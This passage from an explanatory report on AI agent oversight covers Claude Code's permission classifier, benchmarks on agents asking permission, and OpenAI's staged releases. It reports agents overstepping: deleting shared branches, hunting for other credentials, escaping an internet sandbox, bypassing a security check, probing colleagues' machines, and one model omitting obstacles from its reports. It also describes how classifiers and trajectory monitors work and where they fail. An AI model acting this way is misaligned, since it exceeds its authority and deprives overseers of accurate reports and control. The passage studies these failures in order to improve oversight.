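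This is stronger evidence than there is for planted cases or judging first. But the trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. It's also unclear how well the traffic light would detect mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three raters make the same mistake as the first model, a green light could make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

**Automatic protection.** Bainbridge recommends alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly. Volvo had built the Uber car with such a system, automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the car drove itself, to prevent interference between the braking and self-driving systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors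 worked perfectly, but even a less reliable system would have given the pedestrian some protection that didn't depend on the operator.

**Time without automation.** Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impossible. None of the three colonoscopy studies tested such a schedule. It is still an easy precaution for the retailer, whose staff could handle some refunds from start to finish. Alibaba's supervisors already got this practice because they handled most of their chats themselves. Handling ordinary refunds won't teach staff to recognise rare fraud, so they also need training on unusual cases.

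### What a supervised stage measures

When a person approves a bot's actions, the number of errors that reach customers depends on both the bot and the person. Suppose a retailer's bot gets 40 of 2,000 requests wrong and the employee reviewing them catches 30. Ten errors reach customers, a rate of 0.5%. If the retailer treats that as the bot's error rate and removes the employee, the rate rises to 2%.

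A smaller change can also undo the result. Suppose the employee starts supervising four bots and catches only 40% of errors instead of 75%. The share of cases in which an error reaches the customer rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. Even if the vendor then halves the bot's error rate from 2% to 1%, that share only falls to 0.6%, which is still higher than the original 0.5%.

The retailer can estimate how many errors the employee misses by having a second person review the same 2,000 requests without seeing the employee's decisions. Suppose the second reviewer finds 24 errors, 18 of which the employee had also caught. This suggests that the employee catches 18/24, or 75%, of all errors. Since the employee caught 30 in total, the bot made about 30/0.75, or 40. The method assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same errors, as they might with a fluent but wrong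 explanation, the true number is higher.

About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each test car to one. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other took notes. A new tablet made note-taking simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which also let it run more cars. NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A second person might not have seen the pedestrian in time, but would have made it harder for the operator to watch a television show during the drive. Any safety record from before the change came from cars with two people in them. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back, limited the cars to 25 mph and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the operator looks away for several seconds.

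Reducing supervision can improve the remaining checks. An employee who reviews 20 requests a day instead of 200 has time to read each one properly. But if the retailer picks the 20 at random, even a perfect reviewer will see only about a tenth of the errors. The retailer should therefore treat any cut in supervision as a new stage with its own gate, even if the bot and its cases stay the same.

Supervision can also weaken during a stage without anyone deciding to change it. In the Singapore hospital, doctors spent less than half as long on the 60th alert as on the first. The retailer's employee will reach the 60th request on the first morning. Checking how many errors the employee catches is therefore more useful in the last weeks of a stage than in the first weeks, when the work is still new.

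## How AI agents ask for approval and help during open-ended tasks

The retailer's employee approves or refuses one self-contained request at a time, but an AI agent on an open-ended task may take 100 actions before anyone looks at the result. If each action has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a 90% chance of completing the task without errors, each action would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

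This calculation overstates the harm from some mistakes and understates it from others. A coding agent that writes a faulty function, runs a test and fixes the fault has done no harm, but a wrong assumption at step 5 can spoil the next 95 steps. A company therefore needs to work out which actions could do lasting damage, and get a person's decision before the agent takes them.

### Why confidence isn't enough

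Under the cost rule, a system acts when its chance of being right is high enough, given the cost of a mistake. For an agent, that cost depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can move a picture to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or delete it permanently. It may be equally sure in both cases that nobody wants the picture. Suppose a review costs $5, restoring a file from the trash costs $1, and losing it permanently costs $200. The agent should never ask before moving the picture to the trash, but it should ask before permanently deleting it unless it is at least 97.5% sure that nobody wants it.

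Authorisation is harder to fit into the rule. Suppose the agent investigating the shop's delivery complaints works out that one courier is to blame. It may be 99% sure that cancelling the courier's contract is best for the shop, and it may be right, but it still doesn't have permission to cancel it.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes incidents in which its coding agent, Claude Code, overstepped while trying to do what the user wanted. One user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's. In a third case, the agent got a login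 error and began searching for other credentials it could use.

### Three permission tiers in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and some switched them off. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
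| 1 | Reading and searching files, and specific actions that the user has allowed in advance | The action runs |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | The action runs, because the user can review the changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, such as system commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks the action |

Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The second tier relies on version control, which records each change to a project and can reverse it. This is reasonable protection for unreleased code, but it would be weaker if the shop's website read its delivery estimates directly from the project folder, because customers would see a wrong estimate before the manager did.

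The classifier is a second language model that works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass and go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, it reviews the same material in the second stage, reasoning step by step, and can overrule the block.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action. Withholding the tool results protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. But withholding the results also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name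 in a database or made it up.

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, the chance of three blocks in a row would be about one in 16 million, and reaching 20 would take an average of 5,000 actions. Reaching either limit therefore usually has a systematic cause. The agent may keep trying to do something the user wouldn't want, or the classifier may not know which systems the company trusts. Anthropic's product manual, *Permission modes*, says the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information.

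Some runs have no person available to help, such as those a company starts automatically overnight. The original version of auto mode ended such a run at the limit. According to Anthropic's manual, the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This saves hours of work when the classifier is wrong to refuse, but it also gives an agent that keeps trying to do the wrong thing unlimited attempts to get past a classifier that sometimes allows actions it should refuse.

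### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on its own employees' use of Claude Code and on invented attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

| Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an overreaching action (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed data to leave (1,000 invented attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

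The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks but more than doubles the misses. With the first stage alone, an agent would face an average of 17 wrongful blocks per 200 classified actions and would spend much of its time looking for ways around them. With both stages, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. That is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongful block. If every wrongful block ended the session, more than half of tasks this long would fail because of one.

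The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. That range accounts only for chance, not for how the actions were selected. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes any overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to detect.

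In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's history on the server, and the classifier treated the user's request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

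The current manual sets a strict standard for consent. To lift a block, a user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch the agent may overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. If the classifier applies this standard reliably, it should miss fewer overreaching actions, but users will have to spell out more of what they want.

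Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar system called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the Auto-review classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The 4% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it includes justified blocks, while Anthropic's figure counts only harmless actions. Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of internal use, and on invented dangerous cases. They don't report what share of dangerous actions it missed, so a low interruption rate could mean that the classifier is accurate or that it is lenient.

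Cursor's classifier can also open files in the project. Whether a command to run a script is safe can depend on what the script contains, so reading the files should improve the classifier's decisions. But the files could contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead it, which Anthropic's design is meant to keep out. Both companies measured their own products, and their figures don't show how the two systems would perform on the same actions.

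### A test against human approval

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a test on 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the research on habitual approval.

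The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it probably overstates the difference on real projects. The testers were paid to finish tasks in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had little reason to worry about a command that might wipe the system. The test also measured only whether they approved dangerous commands, not how often auto mode would have blocked commands they wanted.

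Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a language model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both modes were equally safe.

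An outside company, Apollo Research, tested the classifier with invented attacks and gave some of the successful ones to Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so it hadn't simply learned to recognise the examples.

By August, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of prompts for single actions, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a decision about the direction of the work than with the 60th request to run a command. The shop's manager might do more good by spending five minutes on the agent's plan than by dividing the same time among 60 actions.

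### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

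Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving an experienced group who found it useful. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Some interruptions are also not supervision. Users were supplying technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

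The agent also stopped itself, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
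| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was a request for approval. Most of the others were requests for something only the user could supply, such as a preference or a password, so a classifier couldn't replace those stops. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, although the study didn't measure whether it stopped at the right moments.

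A second part of the study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Some form of human involvement was found in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. But irreversible actions probably cluster, so many tasks have none and a few have several.

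These figures describe one company's models, and Claude did the classifying. It sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Anthropic could examine only single actions, not whole tasks, for agents built by other companies, and couldn't always distinguish real work from tests. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where version control makes most mistakes easy to undo. An agent that emails customers all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

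### Whether agents ask when they lack permission

Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. Each contained an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students had labelled the scenarios beforehand. The table shows how often five of the models disagreed with the students' majority label.

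| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 26% |

Most of the models leaned towards acting. But the students' answers are an unreliable standard, since they were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Agreement with them can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words, such as those about deletion, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, even though it had no way to assess risk. The benchmark contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the user asked for the action or whether anyone can undo it. The rule changed its answer in only nine pairs, while the models shifted in the expected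 direction in 46% to 71% of them.

The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user's instruction no longer asked for the action. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. This is worrying for an agent that sends messages or publishes pages, although the scenarios for each factor came from only three situations.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked the user less often than when they had only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 48% to 4%. It isn't clear what caused the drop, because the tests differed in several ways. In the second test, the models had to devise the action themselves, and nothing mentioned permission. But a company can't assume that an agent that gives careful answers about hypothetical actions will be equally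 careful when carrying out tasks.

Clear rules helped a lot. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested followed it 97% to 100% of the time. For the shop, "ask before you email anyone outside the company" is therefore much safer than "ask if you're unsure". Such rules can't cover everything an agent might try, but they can cover the few kinds of action that would do the most damage.

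Another test, AuthorizationBench, which Pochampally summarises, contains 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first. They overstepped more under ordinary pressure to finish the task than in response to planted instructions, so blocking attackers would solve only part of the problem.

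### Whether agents ask when they lack information

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, and left out facts that the models could get by asking. When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were unworkable, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts.

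Asking more questions wouldn't be enough to fix this. The tasks also included similarly worded facts that made no difference to the best plan, and the agents uncovered 32% to 41% of these, compared with 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered. Because the agents were only slightly better at finding the important facts, much of the person's time would go on answering questions that didn't affect the plan.

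The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions with each of three models on workplace tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the two models that asked did so after 43% and 50% of their actions. If the answer changes the goal at that point, the agent may have to discard all its work so far. Not asking was not always a mistake, because an agent can sometimes succeed despite a gap in its instructions. All three models are now out of date.

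An agent that works for the same person for months could save both of them trouble by asking once about lasting rules, such as whether the person always wants to see emails to couriers before they go out. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight agents and found that they rarely asked about such rules, even when instructed or forced to ask questions. Giving them the missing rules raised their accuracy on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points. The people and rules in the test were invented, so the gain for real users may be smaller.

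Product design can make agents ask fewer questions. According to Anthropic's manual, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. This suits someone who wants to leave the agent alone for an hour. But auto mode's classifier only checks for dangerous actions, so an agent that misunderstands the goal could spend that hour making harmless but useless edits without being blocked.

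### What the agent should hand over

When an agent asks for approval or help, a person has to be able to answer, and the agent has to be able to use the answer. Pochampally tested whether agents could use the answer by replying "Yes, go ahead with that action" to every question they asked in the simulated tasks. Agents took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. The reply worked far less often for questions that offered an alternative (65%) or asked about timing (33%), because "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow?" An approval prompt should therefore ask for one decision, and a question with several possible answers should list them.

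Suppose the shop's agent has traced the complaints to one courier and needs approval to change the delivery estimates on the website. Its request should include details of that change, as well as the original goal, the steps so far and a saved state.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| The request, word for word | "Find out why delivery complaints rose last month and fix the problem" |
| Limits the manager set | "Don't contact the couriers until I've seen the figures" |
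| The exact action | Change the estimate from two days to three for the 1,140 products that Courier B delivers |
| Why the agent stopped | Every visitor will see the change, and the request didn't mention the website |
| The evidence | Courier B delivered 38% of parcels late, compared with 9% for the others |
| What the agent hasn't checked | Whether last month's strike explains the delays |
| What has already changed | Nothing outside the agent's own notes |
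| How to undo it | Restore the saved estimates, although some customers will have ordered by then |
| If nobody answers | Leave the estimates alone and finish the report |

The limits need their own line because an agent can lose an instruction from 80 steps earlier. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software condenses older messages. The manual warns that auto mode may lose a limit when condensing removes the message that stated it, and advises users to turn important limits into fixed rules.

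The original request helps the manager see how far the agent has moved from it. This is especially important when one agent delegates work to another. As Anthropic explains, the second agent receives the first one's instructions as though they came from the user, so everything in them looks authorised. If the first agent tells the second to renegotiate the courier's contract, the second cannot tell that no person asked for this. The record should therefore show whether each instruction came from a person or an agent.

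The manager should be able to check the agent's conclusion, as with a chatbot's summary. A link to the delivery data and a list of the changes would let the manager check the 38% figure in a minute.

If the manager answers the next morning, the situation may have changed. For example, someone may have edited the estimates or switched half of the products to another courier. Before resuming, the agent should compare the current state with the recorded one and ask again if the approved action would now have a different effect.

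The record is also useful after the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out later what had happened. Being able to work out what happened matters even for actions that nobody had to approve. If complaints rise again in March, the manager will want to know who changed the estimates and why.

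### Whether a person should have to approve every action

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. It found in its usage study that experienced users move away from this kind of supervision, and it expects such a requirement to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather have rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

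The later test on paid testers supports the first half of this argument. If people refuse only one dangerous command in seven, requiring them to approve every command offers little protection. It may even make them less safe, because people who tire of prompts can switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A classifier that misses one overreaching action in six is a clear improvement for those users, though Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who reads each command carefully.

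Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, and an agent that runs for hours uses more of the service Anthropic sells. Most of the evidence for the argument comes from a company that would benefit if regulators accepted it, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control users give up, the greater the risk to people. They oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. Their case for keeping people in command doesn't depend on approval prompts working well. They say the balance of risks and benefits depends on the task and on how people are involved, so their argument is compatible with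 letting an agent edit files without asking.

They would find it harder to accept a second AI system as the main limit on the first. A sandbox sets a limit in advance by confining an agent to a closed part of a computer, whereas a classifier judges each action separately and sometimes gets it wrong. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI checks as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users couldn't always control those checks. Michael and Roesner want permissions that take little effort to set, that ordinary software enforces the same way every time, and that users can change or withdraw.

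*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that works out which actions a user's request implies, including details such as the amount of a payment and the account that receives it. Any other action brings up a prompt. If a manager asks the agent to refund £40 to a customer, that refund goes through, but a refund of £400 or a payment to another account brings up a prompt. This works best when the request determines the actions. A request like "Fix the problem with deliveries" implies almost nothing specific, so the system would have to either guess or ask about nearly everything.

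Users could instead write standing rules for whole categories of action, but a rule that suits one case may not suit another. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes this problem in an earlier system that turned single decisions into general rules. A rule to ask every time also doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would avoid much of the disagreement. Approving 1,000 actions at ten seconds each takes almost three hours. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a person could spend two minutes on each of those eight and finish in 16 minutes. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The difficulty is identifying the eight irreversible actions. Fixed rules can catch payments, emails and permanent deletions, but they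 may miss a harmless-looking edit that starts an irreversible process elsewhere.

Regulators also need a rule they can check. They can easily see whether a product shows an approval prompt, but it is much harder to tell whether its users could intervene effectively. Regulators could require companies to plant dangerous actions in a sample of sessions and report how many the whole system stops, whether a person or a classifier catches them. Companies could then rely on a classifier if they trust it, but would have to show that people read the prompts if they prefer to use those.

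## How AI agents and the models behind them are released in stages

In 2019 OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest, because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for, even before anyone outside the company has used it, so staging now begins inside the company.

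### From training to general access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages. During research, staff train and test a model in sandboxes. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, other people and organisations can use it too, though the riskiest features are sometimes limited to selected testers at first. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

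The protections change from stage to stage. During training, OpenAI can't yet count on a model to behave as intended, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. To get real work from the model, employees have to connect it to real systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, explains that they can give it more access to the internet and to the company's chat service, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risks, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

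OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets written rules for models with dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also minimise them during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. As with Utah's standard of "consistent safety", people have to judge what is sufficient, and at OpenAI the leaders who make that judgement are also responsible for the cost of a delay.

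In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those California requires for driverless cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to a given context, so an argument that a model is safe for 50 supervised employees doesn't show that it is safe for the public. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it can't yet meet, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

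### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal stage that exposed serious faults in a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When the company gave the model to staff for limited, monitored use, it began doing things that the existing tests hadn't revealed.

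Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, and after an hour it found a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

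In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem and tried to retrieve their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it bypassed the check. It reported its actions and reasons to the user, so the problem was in the approval system, which allowed the individual steps.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It reports that improving the model on these tests also made it safer in real use. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and it trained a model on this skill that kept to its limits for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the model's whole trajectory and can stop a session, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

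Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored access for a limited group. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is a clear example of a stage working as intended, but OpenAI is the only source for it and gives few numbers. OpenAI doesn't report how many employees used the model, how many sessions they ran, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. Several weeks without a serious incident could mean 100 sessions or 100,000, and 100,000 would be much stronger evidence. The replays are also hard to interpret because the model may not misbehave the same way each time.

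The label "low severity" partly reflects luck. In one of the missed cases, when its commands hung, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. A company deciding whether to widen access should rate such actions by the harm they could have done if they had succeeded.

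Outsiders may soon be able to check some claims of this kind. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces that four organisations will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the plan but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

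Political pressure was also a factor. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is the state's allegation, but it is another reason not to rely on examples that OpenAI selected itself.

### How trajectory monitoring works

In the permission systems described earlier, a reviewer who approves actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of them. Suppose the shop's agent exports customers' addresses to work out which areas get late parcels, and saves the file in a folder of reports. Two hours later, it shares the folder with a courier so the courier can see a chart. A reviewer might reasonably allow each action, but together they give another company every customer's address.

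A trajectory monitor compares an agent's whole sequence of actions with the user's request and limits. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint or safety boundary. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can investigate and let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

This leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, so users may be less likely to dismiss its alerts out of habit. Planted violations, like the retailer's fake requests, would show how many users still let the model continue.

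*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a stricter process that OpenAI later set up for its own research. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

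The default therefore favours stopping, which is sensible when a mistake could affect people outside the company. But if both half-hours run out, the model could keep working for an hour after the system first detected the problem, which is all the time the long-running model needed to get out of its sandbox.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the control system goes down. Detecting the problem and deciding what to do now take longer than switching the model off. OpenAI could pause the model as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, but this would interrupt more harmless work.

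Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies considerably between tasks. For an agent that can change live systems, monitoring may be cheaper than having a person read hours of its work. The expense would be hard to justify for an agent that only sorts old delivery records on a disconnected computer.

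### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI's Astra models show how a company can stage access to a model by feature, hold one back, and start again with the next.

In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

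OpenAI planned a general release, but it would first limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, then extend them to more people doing defensive work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the limit probably cost it some sales.

Here most users get a restricted model and a chosen few get more of its capabilities, whereas the shop's 5% stage gives a few customers the whole bot. Restricting most users makes sense when the harm depends on who is asking. But trusted testers can't show how an attacker would use the same features, so OpenAI also needs people to attack the model deliberately.

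When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with the remaining 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and looks for signs of misuse across conversations.

Customers also got a version of the internal monitoring. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. If a company is running Astra through its own software, the monitor stops the task instead. A business that leaves an agent working overnight therefore needs a person or another system to pick up the unfinished work. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated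 to cybersecurity.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, didn't pass, and OpenAI held it back in late September. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was also unhappy with how the model told users about the work it had done. For anyone relying on escalation, this reporting matters as much as scope, because a person can't correct a problem that the agent leaves out. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't tell whether it missed narrowly without knowing where the bar was.

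OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to trick into complying with some high-risk requests, and adjusted what the model refuses. OpenAI also limited the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a smaller, separately approved group.

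These results make it hard to tell what changed between the rejected version and the released one. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, and GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-6 on one aspect of reporting. GPT-6.2 could still be much better than GPT-6.1, but the comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show that. A company choosing a model for unattended work would want all three versions' scores on the same test.

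### Whether limited use finds the right problems

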